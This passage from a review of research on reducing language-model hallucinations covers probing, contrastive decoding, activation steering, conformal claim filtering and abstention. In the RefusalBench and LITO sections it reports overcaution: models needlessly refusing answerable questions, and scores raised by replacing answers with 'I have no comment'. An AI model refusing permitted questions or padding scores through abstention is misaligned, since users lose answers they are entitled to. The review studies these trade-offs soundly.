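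Customers can instead pass the finished text through an open model and probe that model's states. In tests by Obeso and colleagues, probes usually lost only 0.02 to 0.04 of AUROC when a different model had written the answers, and larger probed models worked better. The small loss suggests that these probes respond mostly to the text and what the probed model has learned about it, not to uncertainty specific to the model that wrote it. A small probed model may therefore be unable to check a fact that only a larger writing model has learned.

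*Grounding Probes* (2026) applied the same idea to RAGTruth, whose responses come from both open and closed models. Its probe scored 0.89 on all responses pooled and averaged 0.86 across the separate tasks. The pooled score is higher partly because error rates differ between tasks and models, so a probe scores better just by recognizing which task or model a response came from. Both scores measure faithfulness to a supplied source rather than truth.

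Hussain and Kantarcioglu, by contrast, found that supervised probes did no better than guessing on RAGTruth. Too little training data may explain this, since they used only 500 of its responses, about 400 of them for training, and one probe took more than 49,000 input numbers per response. On HaluBench, their best probes averaged 0.88 across twelve open models and reached about 0.91 on Llama 3.3 70B, though a text-only comparison scored 0.77 there.

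None of these studies tested a current frontier model, and the largest model they probed has 72 billion parameters. Frontier models have probably learned more obscure facts, so they should make fewer of the errors that probes detect best.

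## Does changing token scores or internal states make text more truthful?

Changing token scores or internal states has made small, older models more truthful on some tests. Newer models have gained little from one of the best-known methods, and a good prompt has sometimes worked better. These methods supply no new facts, so they can help only if the right answer is already in the passage or the model's weights. Context-aware decoding, DoLa and Inference-Time Intervention all date from 2023, and their results are now mostly of historical interest, though later work still builds on these methods.

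### Giving a passage more weight

Context-aware decoding promotes the words that a passage makes more likely. Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, score each candidate word *w* as

score(*w*) = (1 + *a*) · log *p*(*w* with the passage) − *a* · log *p*(*w* without it),

where *a* sets the strength of the adjustment and 0 means ordinary generation.

Suppose a user asks when the observatory opened. The passage gives 1931, but the model learned 1913 in training. With the passage in the input, 1931 has a probability of 0.5 and 1913 has 0.4. Without it, they have 0.1 and 0.7. If *a* is 0.5, undoing the logarithm gives each date a weight of *p*(with) × √(*p*(with) / *p*(without)):

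- 1931: 0.5 × √(0.5 / 0.1) ≈ 1.12
- 1913: 0.4 × √(0.4 / 0.7) ≈ 0.30

Of the probability assigned to the two dates, 1931's share rises from 56% to 79%. If the passage contains a misprint and the observatory opened in 1913, the four probabilities are the same, so 1931 still gets 79% even though it is wrong.

The adjustment helps when the passage is correct and the model underuses it. Shi and colleagues gave LLaMA a document that listed Argentina's World Cup wins in 1978, 1986 and 2022, and it still answered that Argentina had won twice. They also tested several models on Natural Questions, first with the real supporting documents and then with documents in which a random name replaced the right answer. In the second test, an answer counted as correct if it repeated the false name.

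| Model | Real document, ordinary | Real document, adjusted | Altered document, ordinary | Altered document, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 30B | 23.8% | 34.0% | 9.6% | 37.7% |
| FLAN-T5 11B | 85.5% | 82.5% | 73.0% | 77.1% |

LLaMA gave more correct answers with real documents, so it became more truthful. When the documents were altered, it repeated the false name almost four times as often, which made it more faithful to the documents but less truthful. FLAN-T5 already used the documents well and lost three points on the real ones. Shi and colleagues attribute the loss to its earlier training on Natural Questions. Current chat models are also trained extensively to answer from documents, so FLAN-T5's results may better indicate what they would gain. *No-Worse Context-Aware Decoding* (2026), as its title suggests, tries to stop the method from making answers worse.

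### Comparing late layers with early ones

DoLa, short for Decoding by Contrasting Layers, needs no passage. Chuang, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *DoLa*, apply the matrix that produces word scores to earlier layers as well as the last, which shows what the model would have predicted at each one. For every new word, the software picks the early layer whose prediction differs most from the final one and computes

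score(*w*) = log *p*(*w* at the final layer) − log *p*(*w* at the early layer).

Chuang and colleagues illustrate this with the capital of Washington State. "Seattle" is plausible at every layer, while "Olympia" becomes more likely in the later ones. To use invented numbers, suppose "Seattle" has a probability of 0.5 at both an earlier layer and the final one, while "Olympia" rises from 0.05 to 0.4. The ratios of final to earlier probability are 1 and 8, so "Olympia" gets 89% of the probability shared between the two words, although "Seattle" was more likely at the final layer. A very unlikely word could also have a large ratio by accident, so DoLa considers only words with at least a tenth of the top word's final probability.

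The method assumes that facts enter the prediction late. But a late rise can also come from an instruction in the prompt or, as Huang points out in the 2026 review, from an increasingly confident mistake.

Chuang and colleagues tested four sizes of LLaMA on TruthfulQA, with trained judges rating whether each written answer was true and whether it was informative. For LLaMA-33B, the share of answers rated both true and informative rose from 31.7% to 49.1%, while the share rated true fell from 62.5% to 56.4%. Both changes are possible because an answer such as "I have no comment" counts as true but uninformative. The ratings imply this breakdown:

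| Share of answers | Ordinary generation | DoLa |
|---|---|---|
| True and informative | 31.7% | 49.1% |
| True but uninformative | 30.8% | 7.3% |
| False | 37.5% | 43.6% |

DoLa reduced LLaMA-33B's refusals from 38.1% to 8.2% of questions. For every 100 questions, the model gave about 17 more answers that were both true and informative, but also about 6 more that were false. The share of informative answers that were true rose from 46% to 53%, so the improvement did not come only from answering more often. If a true, informative answer earns one point, DoLa raises the total score as long as a false answer loses less than about 2.9 points. False answers increased only at this model size, and at the other three, truthfulness rose by 4 to 12 percentage points.

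### DoLa on newer models

Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025), in *Steering off Course*, repeated the multiple-choice tests on ten models from seven families. They first found that the original scoring wrongly added up DoLa's raw scores without turning them into probabilities, which can raise or lower an answer's score because of its length. On one TruthfulQA measure, LLaMA 7B originally rose from 0.41 to 0.64, but with correct scoring it rose only to 0.52.

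They then tried several groups of early layers for each model and kept the best setting. On the version of TruthfulQA with one right option per question, DoLa improved the scores of two models, the original LLaMA 7B (26% to 32%) and Pythia 6.9B (23% to 26%). Five models stayed the same, and three got worse, including Qwen 2 72B, which fell from 44% to 39%. On a second test, FACTOR, in which a model picks the correct continuation of a news text, LLaMA 7B gained five points and Pythia lost three. The other models changed by at most one point.

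The reason may be that DoLa's main assumption doesn't hold in these models. When Da Silva and colleagues tracked the probabilities of right and wrong answers through the layers, both stayed low and then rose sharply at the same layer. An early layer therefore gives little information about which answer to prefer. They did not repeat the written-answer test, because its judge models were no longer available, so DoLa might still change how often newer models decline to answer.

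In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested DoLa on answers that LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct wrote itself. They counted confident errors, meaning wrong answers whose tokens had an average probability of at least 0.95. On 4,422 questions, DoLa reduced these errors from 324 to 297, or 8.3%, and kept 97.1% of the correct answers. If about half the answers were correct without DoLa, as in the team's larger test of the same model, it lost roughly 65 correct answers while removing 27 confident errors. It may also have corrected some less confident errors, which this count leaves out.

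DoLa considers only words with at least a tenth of the top word's probability, which helps explain its small effect. If the top word has a probability above 0.91, no other word can qualify, because less than 0.09 remains. With its original setting, DoLa therefore can't change the words the model is most confident about. The correct word was also often far down the ranking, below fiftieth in over 35% of the confident errors the team examined.

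*Attention-Guided Layer Selection for Contrastive Decoding in Large Language Models* (2026) uses attention patterns to choose the early layer and reports results equal to or better than DoLa's. The evidence again comes from TruthfulQA and FACTOR, and the paper leaves tests of written answers to future work. It also found that DoLa concentrates probability on one option while the new methods spread it over several, and that each pattern suits a different way of scoring the same questions. Some of the measured gains may therefore reflect how probability is distributed more than any improvement in truthfulness.

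### Shifting attention heads

Inference-Time Intervention changes internal states instead of scores. Li and colleagues used their probes on LLaMA 7B's attention heads to decide where to intervene.

1. Rank the heads by probe accuracy and select the best 48.
2. For each selected head, find the direction from its average output on false answers to its average output on true ones.
3. While the model writes, add a fixed shift along that direction to the head's output at every new word.

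The shift for each head is

*α* · *σ* · *θ*,

where *θ* is the direction, *σ* is the normal spread (standard deviation) of the head's output along it, and *α* is the strength. The best strengths were 15 to 20, so the software moved each selected output by 15 to 20 times its normal spread. Because the shift is the same for every question, an engineer can build it into the model permanently at almost no computing cost.

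On TruthfulQA, the joint score (the share of truthful answers multiplied by the share of informative ones) rose from 30.5% to 42.3%. A shift in a random direction gave only 31.2%, which is good evidence that the chosen direction mattered. But the model also became worse at predicting ordinary web text. Its prediction loss, the average of −ln *p* for the actual next token, rose from 2.16 to 2.41, which means it gave that token about 22% less probability on average.

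Stronger shifts made the model write "I have no comment" more often, and beyond a certain point the joint score fell. The side effects could be larger in other models. In Vicuna, a chat model based on LLaMA, truthfulness rose from 55.6% to 88.6%, but the joint score implies that informative answers fell from about 93% to 84%, and prediction loss rose from 2.63 to 3.36.

When each method could use only 5% of the TruthfulQA questions, LLaMA 7B had a joint score of 49.5% with worked examples in the prompt and 43.5% with shifted heads. Using the prompt and shifting the heads as well raised the score to 51.4%, about two points more than the prompt alone.

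Li and colleagues also applied the TruthfulQA directions, unchanged, to three other datasets. Accuracy rose from 46.6% to 51.3% on Natural Questions, from 89.6% to 91.1% on TriviaQA and from 35.7% to 40.2% on MMLU, a set of exam questions. These results suggest that the directions capture something beyond TruthfulQA's misconceptions. But all three tests compared the probabilities the model gave to answers supplied by the researchers, so the results don't show that the model would write more true answers on its own.

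### Steering only when a probe flags an error

A shift that helps on one question may do harm on another that the model would have answered correctly. Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024), in *Constructing Benchmarks and Interventions for Combating Hallucinations in LLMs*, tested steering that is applied only when a probe predicts an error. Their method for building test sets, WACK (Wrong Answer despite having Correct Knowledge), keeps only questions the model knows, meaning that at least four of five sampled answers are right. Steering has a reasonable chance of working on these questions because the model already has the facts it needs.

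The closed-book test used TriviaQA questions. To induce errors, Simhi and colleagues began the prompt with examples that contained mistakes, such as naming helium as the element with the symbol H. The open-book test used altered passages. One passage gives the number of chromosomes in a human cell as 2, and the model has to answer 2, although it has learned that the number is 46. The open-book results measure faithfulness to the passage, so a higher score can mean more false statements.

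The table gives results for Llama 2 7B. "Preferred" means the model ranked the target answer above the alternative, and "wrote" means the target appeared in the text it generated. Perplexity measures how badly the model predicts Wikipedia text, so lower is better.

| What the software shifted | Open-book, preferred | Open-book, wrote | Perplexity | Closed-book, wrote | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
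| Nothing | 50.0% | 8.3% | 8.4 | 49.4% | 8.4 |
| Attention output, always | 65.3% | 23.0% | 9.0 | 57.0% | 8.3 |
| Attention output, if flagged | 65.0% | 20.3% | 11.0 | 55.6% | 8.4 |
| Whole state, always | 81.3% | 0.5% | 2,465 | 13.9% | 86.1 |
| Whole state, if flagged | 59.3% | 13.9% | 59.3 | 62.2% | 8.5 |

When the software shifted the attention output, it made little difference whether it acted on every question or only on flagged ones. But when it shifted a layer's whole state, acting on every question ruined the closed-book answers, while acting only on flagged ones produced the best result in that test, 62.2%, and barely worsened perplexity.

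The row for constant shifts to the whole state also shows that multiple-choice results can be misleading. The model gave the target answer the higher probability in 81.3% of cases but wrote it in only 0.5%, because the intervention left it unable to produce normal text. A comparison of the two answers' probabilities alone would have ranked this intervention first.

The closed-book errors were also unusually easy to fix. Simhi and colleagues caused them by showing the model bad examples, and the model answered the same questions correctly after good ones. An operator could have removed the bad examples instead. The errors were recoverable by design, and Kim and colleagues found that mitigation methods work far better on recoverable errors than on persistent ones.

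### Trying several strengths

Different questions may need different steering strengths. *Enhanced Language Model Truthfulness with Learnable Intervention and Uncertainty Expression* (Fatahi Bayat, Liu and colleagues, 2024) found that Llama 2 answered some questions correctly only with weak steering and others only with strong steering. The paper's system, LITO, has the model answer every question five times, at strengths from 5 to 25. A small network takes the internal states from the five answers in order and predicts which answers are correct. LITO returns the most confident answer that the network predicts is correct, or "I have no comment" if the network rejects all five.

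The researchers measured success with a score that combines truthfulness and accuracy:

TA = √(truthfulness × accuracy),

where truthfulness is the share of answers that are either right or "I have no comment". On Natural Questions with Llama 2 Chat 7B, LITO raised the score from 29.2 to 38.8. Steering at the best single strength reached 31.7. A simpler rule, which took the most confident of the five answers and withheld it if its confidence was 0.6 or lower, reached 33.5.

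A model can raise its TA score without getting more answers right. Suppose it answers 30 of 100 questions correctly and the rest wrong, for a score of 30. If it replaces 30 of the wrong answers with "I have no comment", its truthfulness doubles to 60%, its accuracy stays at 30% and its score rises to 42. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues report that LITO lost some accuracy as it became more truthful, so much of its gain probably came from declining to answer. On TruthfulQA, steering the same Llama model at the best single strength did as well as LITO (49.9 against 49.6), although the researchers picked that strength after seeing the results.

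LITO's network worked almost as well on other datasets after training on TriviaQA, but less well after training on TruthfulQA, which had only 408 training questions. LITO also takes five times as long as ordinary steering because the model has to write every answer five times.

### Learned corrections

More recent methods choose better places to steer or compute a separate correction for each question. *REAL* (2025) ranks attention heads in a new way and then applies the same kind of shift as Inference-Time Intervention. With GPT-5 mini as the judge, it raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's truthfulness from 57% to 81% and its informativeness from 26% to 40%, which means three in five answers were still rated uninformative.

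Dasgupta, Basu and colleagues (2026), in *ARREST*, replace the fixed shift with a small network of about 33 million parameters. They first record the language model's states at one layer when the prompt contains both the question and its correct answer. They then train the network to turn the states from the question alone into states like the recorded ones. A second network learns to distinguish corrected states from recorded ones, which pushes the first to make more realistic corrections. The language model's weights stay the same.

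The table gives their accuracy figures for LLaMA-3.1-8B. CoQA and TyDi QA are reading-comprehension datasets, and Activation Decoding is another method that changes token scores.

| Method | TruthfulQA | TriviaQA | CoQA | TyDi QA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.0% | 10.1% | 13.3% | 10.5% |
| Chain-of-Verification | 27.1% | 14.3% | 15.0% | 13.6% |
| Self-reflection | 27.8% | 13.8% | 13.7% | 18.7% |
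| DoLa | 25.3% | 14.3% | 18.3% | 11.0% |
| Inference-Time Intervention | 23.5% | 14.7% | 16.5% | 13.0% |
| Activation Decoding | 23.8% | 44.2% | 16.3% | 13.6% |
| ARREST | 26.9% | 49.2% | 19.7% | 22.4% |

ARREST did best on three of the four datasets. On TruthfulQA, both prompt-only methods did slightly better, although Dasgupta and colleagues describe ARREST as an improvement over all the benchmarks.

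The jump on TriviaQA from 10.1% to 49.2% is hard to trust because the starting figure is far too low. In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang and colleagues gave the base version of LLaMA-3.1-8B a few worked examples, and it correctly answered 55.3% of a combined set of TriviaQA and PopQA questions. If it had scored only 10% on TriviaQA, it would have needed about 90% on PopQA, which asks about many obscure subjects.

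The difference probably comes from the prompts and the grading. Dasgupta and colleagues judged whether an answer was correct by its similarity to a reference answer, using BLEURT, an automatic metric. A base model prompted without worked examples may give the right name and then ramble, which lowers the similarity. If ARREST taught the model to give short answers in the expected form, the model's score would rise even if it recalled no more facts.

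### Small models and short answers

All the steering studies described here tested truthfulness on models with at most 13 billion parameters. Li and colleagues, Simhi and colleagues and *REAL* used models with about 7 billion, and LITO's tests ranged from GPT-2 to a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2. Researchers have tested changes to token scores on larger models, up to 72 billion parameters for DoLa, but the larger models in the 2025 retest did not benefit. No study here tested a current frontier model, and outside researchers couldn't steer a closed one.

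The answers in these tests were also short. Simhi and colleagues checked only the first 20 tokens, and Dasgupta and colleagues allowed 64. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues say they don't know how LITO would perform on longer text. A fixed shift acts on every word, so any damage to fluency or relevance can build up more over a biography than over a one-word answer.

Some test sets are very small. *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) reports better truthfulness for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B with little change in general ability. It split 81 TruthfulQA questions between finding the steering direction and testing it. If the split was even, each test question accounted for about 2.5 percentage points of the score.

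### Side effects

Steering can also have unintended effects on a model's behaviour. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) compared steering with prompting across many behaviours. Steering worked at least as well as prompting for personality traits but much worse for imitating public figures, which requires knowledge about them. Steered models often strayed from the user's request, and their coherence scores averaged 49.3, against about 88 for prompted models. The experiments did not test factual accuracy, but steering's poor results on a task that requires knowledge make it doubtful as a way to correct factual errors.

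*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) measured how steering affects language quality, general ability, safety and reliability. On the two models it tested, any steering method that achieved more of the intended change than a prompt also caused more side effects overall. This matches the prompt comparison in the Inference-Time Intervention study, so any new steering method needs to be compared with a good prompt. Stronger steering generally increased both the intended change and the side effects, a trade-off that a test at a single strength can hide. Huang therefore recommends measuring the intended effect at several strengths, with a limit on how much general ability the model may lose.

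Engineers may be able to predict some side effects of steering. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) measured how steering each of 67 behaviours affected the others in three open models. Side effects were common and often asymmetric. For example, steering towards one behaviour could strengthen a second, while steering towards the second weakened the first. The researchers' forecasts ranked the likely side effects and predicted whether each behaviour would become stronger or weaker. An engineer who wants a more truthful model could use such a forecast to decide which other behaviours to test before release.

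## When should a doubtful claim be removed or an answer withheld?

Removing a doubtful claim makes sense if a false claim would do much more harm than losing a true one. Most claims by a good model are true, so even an accurate detector can flag more true claims than false ones. Searching again or showing the reader a warning is therefore often better than deleting the claim.

### Acting on a flag

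If a detector flags the claim "Ruiz directs the observatory", the system can search for more evidence, mark the claim as uncertain, delete it, or decline to answer the question.

Deleting doubtful claims can remove a lot of correct text. Suppose 50 of 1,000 claims are false, and a detector catches 90% of the false ones while wrongly flagging 10% of the true ones. It flags 45 false claims and 95 true ones, so deleting every flagged claim removes about two true claims for each false one.

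However, only 5 of the 860 remaining claims are false, so the error rate falls from 5% to 0.6%. Deletion is worthwhile in this example if a false claim does more than about 2.1 times as much harm as a true claim does good. That is likely for drug doses and less likely for background details in a biography.

The system can use the same flags to choose which claims to look up. It would look up 140 claims instead of 1,000 and still cover 45 of the 50 errors. A search can also supply the right name, although it may return an outdated page.

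Withholding a whole answer because one claim is flagged works badly for long text. If each claim has an independent 14% chance of being flagged, a system that does this would withhold about 95% of answers containing 20 claims. *SpanUQ* (2026), which describes a detector for individual passages, similarly argues against giving the whole answer a single score, because that forces an all-or-nothing decision.

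### Choosing a cut-off with conformal factuality

A system that deletes doubtful claims needs a cut-off for how much doubt to allow. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, choose this cut-off using labelled examples, which lets them set a limit on how often an error remains.

1. GPT-4 drafts an answer and splits it into separate claims.
2. The software scores each claim. In the best version, GPT-4 writes five more answers to the same question and counts how many contain the claim.
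3. People label the claims in a set of calibration examples as right or wrong. For each example, the software finds the lowest cut-off that leaves only correct claims.
4. The software sorts these cut-offs and picks one high enough to meet the target.
5. For a new question, it deletes every claim that scores below the chosen cut-off, and GPT-4 merges the rest into an answer.

For example, suppose a calibration draft contains four claims. "Ruiz is an astronomer" appears in all five extra answers, "the observatory opened in 1931" in four, "Ruiz directs the observatory" in three, and "the directorship began in 2015" in one. If the last two are false, the draft needs a cut-off of 4. If the false claim that Ruiz directs the observatory had appeared in all five answers, the software could have made the draft correct only by deleting every claim, since an empty answer counts as correct.

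With nine calibration drafts and a target of 80%, the software picks the eighth lowest of the nine cut-offs. A new draft also has a lowest safe cut-off, though nobody knows what it is. If the new question comes from the same population as the nine, its cut-off is equally likely to fall in any of ten positions among theirs. In eight of those positions it is no higher than the chosen one, so the remaining claims are all correct. With *n* examples and an allowed failure rate *α*, the software picks the cut-off in position (*n* + 1)(1 − *α*), rounded up. The guarantee is

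P(every remaining claim is correct) ≥ 1 − *α*.

This 80% probability is an average over calibration sets and new questions, so it isn't guaranteed for any particular answer or topic. If two thirds of the questions concern famous people, the system could be right on 95% of those and 50% of the rest and still average 80%. An answer that fails may contain one false claim or several.

The guarantee also requires new questions to resemble the calibration questions. An answer counts as correct if the judge accepts it, so a judge that relies on the observatory's outdated staff page would accept "Ruiz directs the observatory."

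Mohri and Hashimoto tested the method on 50 questions from each of three datasets, checking claims with Google and labelling them by hand. About 25% of GPT-4's original biographies were free of errors, and deleting about half the claims raised that to about 80%. On Natural Questions, deleting a quarter of the claims raised the share of fully correct answers by about 15 percentage points. On mathematics problems, deleting about a tenth of the claims produced a similar gain.

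The filtered biographies were shorter but still readable. In one about the Canadian journalist Michael Valpy, the filter removed his date and place of birth and a claim about three award nominations, but kept the account of his career. With so few calibration examples, the share of fully correct answers varied between random splits of the data, with a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points. An operator who uses one small set to calibrate for 80% fully correct answers could get noticeably fewer.

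### Changed data and empty answers

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, tested what happens when new answers differ from the calibration examples. They gave open models reference texts with enough information to answer each question, then filtered the models' answers. When they set the cut-off using claims written by GPT-4 instead of the model under test, the share of fully correct answers could fall below the target, especially on mathematics and at high targets. An operator who changes the model may therefore have to label new examples.

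They then replaced 10%, 25% or 50% of the true claims in the test answers with plausible false ones. Correctness fell sharply as the share of false claims grew. Adding enough false claims to the calibration examples brought correctness back to the target, but many more answers were empty. The theorem assumes that the calibration and test data are alike, so these results don't contradict it, but a working system may have no easy way to tell when that assumption has failed.

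Empty answers can also make a filter look better than it is. Suppose a filter empties 60 of 100 answers, and 30 of the other 40 are fully correct. The usual measure counts empty answers as correct and gives a score of 90%, although only 75% of the non-empty answers are fully correct. Chen and colleagues therefore also measured how many answers contained at least one claim, and whether an answer still contained enough correct information to answer the question. The second measure detects cases where a filter keeps ten true statements about an observatory but deletes the name the user asked for.

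A small model may be good enough to score claims. In tests, one trained to judge whether a text supports a claim matched or outperformed much larger language models at this task, using a small fraction of the computation.

Conformal abstention applies the same idea to whole answers. As Huang describes it, the system samples several responses, measures how similar they are and uses a calibrated threshold to decide whether to answer. This limits the risk of error to a chosen level only if the calibration questions match the ones the system is used on.

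An uncalibrated confidence threshold can make answers worse. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues applied a fixed threshold of 0.6 to steered answers. It helped Llama 2 Chat 7B on Natural Questions, but on science questions it lowered GPT-2 Large's combined score for truthfulness and accuracy from 40.0 to 27.8. GPT-2 is very old, but the result shows why operators should set thresholds separately for each model and task.

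### Prompts that permit "I don't know"

The simplest way to get a model to abstain is to tell it to. In *Not All Needles Are Found*, Ebrahimzadeh and Salili (2026) inserted invented facts into long texts made from Balzac's novels and asked four models 30 questions at a time. One prompt asked for the most logical answer. The other added that, if the answer was not in the text, the model should say it did not know. The table shows how often the models found facts stated in the text and how often they avoided making things up.

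| Model | Found facts, ordinary prompt | Found facts, "don't know" prompt | Avoided fabrication, ordinary prompt | Avoided fabrication, "don't know" prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 98.4% | 98.0% | 86.5% | 87.0% |
| GPT-5 mini | 96.4% | 90.3% | 74.1% | 89.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 78.7% | 78.8% | 83.2% | 82.4% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 99.4% | 98.7% | 86.7% | 91.2% |

The instruction helped DeepSeek with little downside and barely affected Gemini or Claude. GPT-5 mini fabricated much less but also missed more facts that were in the text. At its maximum input length of 272,000 tokens, its score for finding facts fell from 89% to 72%, while its score for avoiding fabrication rose from 73% to 90%.

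Whether the instruction is worth using depends on how often the text contains the answer. If it does for 90 of 100 questions, then at maximum length GPT-5 mini would lose about 15 correct answers and avoid about 2 fabrications. If it does for only 50, the model would lose about 8 or 9 correct answers and avoid about as many fabrications. The experiment used fiction from one author, and GPT-5 mini graded all the answers, including its own, so the exact figures may not apply to other documents.

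### Decoding with an abstention branch

As Kim, Kim and colleagues (2024) explain in *When to Speak, When to Abstain*, Contrastive Decoding with Abstention (CDA) weighs a memory score from the question alone, a passage score from the question with a passage, and an abstention score from a prompt that tells the model to decline if it lacks the answer. The score for each candidate word is

score = *w*ₘ · memory score + *w*ₚ · passage score + (1 − *w*ₘ − *w*ₚ) · abstention score.

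To set the weights, the software compares the model's uncertainty on the real prompt with its uncertainty on a version in which placeholders replace the question and passage. This gives a confidence value for memory, *r*ₘ, and one for the passage, *r*ₚ. The weights are then

*w*ₘ = *r*ₘ² / (*r*ₘ + *r*ₚ) and *w*ₚ = *r*ₚ² / (*r*ₘ + *r*ₚ).

If *r*ₘ is 0.1 and *r*ₚ is 0.8, the passage gets a weight of 0.71 and abstention gets 0.28. If both are 0.1, abstention gets 0.9, and the model will probably decline to answer.

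The researchers built a test in which the model knew the answer to half the questions, and half the passages were relevant. In a quarter of the cases, the model had neither the knowledge nor a relevant passage, so it should have abstained. The next table shows their figures for Llama 3 8B on Natural Questions, converted to shares of all questions. "Blend without abstention" is an earlier method that combines only the memory and passage scores.

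| Method | Right | Withheld | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passage in the prompt | 50.0% | 0.3% | 49.8% |
| Prompt that permits abstention | 38.4% | 18.9% | 42.7% |
| Blend without abstention | 62.4% | 0.1% | 37.5% |
| CDA | 52.3% | 15.2% | 32.5% |
| CDA with smoothed weights | 53.2% | 15.1% | 31.7% |

CDA did better than the abstention prompt. The published scores imply that both methods correctly withheld an answer in about 11 of every 100 cases. CDA withheld an answer needlessly in about 4 of every 100, compared with about 7 for the prompt. However, CDA still gave a wrong answer in more than half of the cases with no usable source.

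The comparison with the blend is closer. CDA gave about 10 fewer right answers and about 5 fewer wrong ones per 100 questions, so it is better only if a wrong answer does more than twice as much harm as a right answer does good. With smoothed weights, that threshold falls to about 1.6 times.

CDA also takes roughly twice as much computation as ordinary generation. The researchers assumed that every passage was true and checked only whether it was relevant. So an outdated page that names Ruiz without hedging would get a high weight, and CDA would be unlikely to abstain.

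### Needless refusals and missed refusals

*RefusalBench* (Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) starts with answerable questions and damages them to different degrees, because a test made up only of unanswerable questions would give a perfect score to a model that always refused. Its 176 kinds of edit introduce problems such as ambiguity, contradictions, missing information and false premises. A competent model should still answer after a mild edit, but after a moderate or severe one it should refuse and give the right reason.

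The test covered over 30 models. Claude Sonnet 4 had the highest refusal accuracy on questions with a single document, at 73.0%, but scored only 36.1% on questions with several documents, where DeepSeek-R1 was best at 47.4%. These scores understate how often the models refused when they should have, because a refusal that gives the wrong reason counts as a failure.

GPT-4o answered only 4.3% of the single-document questions it should have refused, but it also refused over 60% of the answerable ones. If one question in ten had a flawed source, a model with those rates would miss a needed refusal on fewer than one question in 200 and refuse needlessly on more than half. Models that missed fewer refusals generally made more needless ones (a correlation of −0.78).

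Longer reasoning improved Claude Sonnet 4's refusal accuracy by less than one point. Training on preferences between answers helped more, improving refusal accuracy at every model size in the OLMo 2 family, which suggests that developers can teach models when to refuse. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. The edits were also artificial, although a human expert approved 93.1% of a sample of the single-document cases and 88.3% of the multi-document cases.

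### Do warnings help readers?

Marking a claim as uncertain keeps it available and lets the reader decide whether to believe it. This works only if the marking helps readers tell false claims from true ones, instead of just making them trust everything less.

*The Performance-Perception Gap in Hallucination-Risk Visualization* (Kamei, Sakata and colleagues, 2026) reports a small experiment in which highlighting doubtful sentences helped people answer more accurately. Twelve people answered quiz questions about fictional company documents. They were given AI answers, some of which contained inserted errors, and could also open the documents. Accuracy was 78.1% without highlighting, 84.4% when the software highlighted doubtful sentences in one colour, and 87.5% when it used separate colours for sentences that contradicted the documents and sentences that the documents didn't support. Adding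 written explanations gave 86.9%.

The detector in this experiment was unusually accurate. It flagged all 104 sentences with inserted errors and only 19 of 501 supported sentences, so about 85% of its flags were correct, compared with 32% in the example of 1,000 claims. The researchers also reversed the labels for some answers. Accuracy was 78.6% on those answers and 90.0% on answers with correct labels. The two sets of answers were for different questions, so the gap is only weak evidence that wrong highlights mislead people.

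The participants ranked the display with explanations as the most useful, although it didn't improve their accuracy. They opened the documents less often with explanations (9.1 times per 20 tasks) than with two colours alone (12.3), though this difference could be due to chance.

Other studies give reasons to be wary of explanations. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, while clickable sources increased reliance on right answers and reduced it on wrong ones. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), explanations written by a model made people worse at spotting wrong answers. Retrieved passages balanced speed and accuracy better for simple checks, but the full document may be better for complex ones.

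*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) cites research in which displaying confidence scores brought people's trust closer to the model's actual reliability but did not make their decisions more accurate. If ten answers each carry a well-calibrated label of 70%, about three are wrong, and the labels don't show which ones.

People also interpret such labels differently. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, interviewed eight chatbot users. Some took a percentage to mean the chance that the answer was right, while others took it to mean the share of the answer that was accurate or came from the cited source. One thought high confidence meant that the system had already checked the answer.

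The same researchers showed 5,151 Americans a chatbot answer about gardening, mathematics or medicine with various confidence and source labels. The labels slightly changed how participants judged the chatbot, but the effect disappeared once participants learned whether the answer was right. The experiment measured opinions, so it doesn't show whether the labels would lead to better decisions. Warren and colleagues also cite a study in which highlighting uncertain text reduced reliance on wrong answers but made people reject more correct ones.

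Text without a warning can mislead too. *SpanUQ* cautions that readers may assume the system has checked everything it did not highlight. Errors that a model repeats in every sample often escape detection, so "Ruiz" could go unmarked in a paragraph full of warnings about smaller details.

### The case for withholding

Withholding an answer protects people who wouldn't check it. In a survey of 1,000 American chatbot users by Warren and colleagues, only 14 said they always verified answers. Asking the chatbot how confident it was ranked near the bottom of the checks they used. They considered it most important to know about low confidence in health advice (79%), legal matters (77%) and financial planning (72%). An error in these areas can be harmful, and someone without training may be unable to spot it even after a warning.

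But withholding an answer takes away information that the user could have checked. A user who sees "Ruiz (unconfirmed)" can call the observatory and ask about that name, which they couldn't do after a refusal. Silent deletion can also mislead, because readers of a biography without a birth date can't tell whether the model lacked the date or a filter removed it.

The best-supported option is therefore to withhold only the doubtful part and say so. Huang adds that when a question rests on an unsupported premise, it may be right to decline and explain why. For example, if someone asks who runs the observatory, telling them it closed in 2020 is more useful than saying "I don't know".

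Current methods are not yet good at explaining why they withhold an answer. CDA declines without giving a reason, and its designers leave explanations to future work. In the single-document part of RefusalBench, GPT-4o refused nearly all the questions it should have, but identified the right kind of problem only 54.1% of the time. Models often cited missing information when the problem was an ambiguous question or a source with the wrong level of detail. This could lead a user to look for another document when rewording the question would have been enough.

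## Which errors does each intervention fix?

Interventions that add no information mostly fix recoverable errors, which some rewording of the question would also correct. Fixing persistent errors usually requires an outside source. In the broadest comparison so far, which used two small models, even methods that supply outside knowledge corrected only about one in five persistent errors. Larger models store more facts, and more of their errors seem to be failures to recall facts they have stored.

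### Fourteen methods on the same questions

Kim and colleagues, who audited uses of the word "hallucination", tested 14 methods on Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B. The models answered questions from TriviaQA and SimpleQA without any documents to consult. The researchers asked each method's designers to run the experiments, which makes faulty reimplementations less likely.

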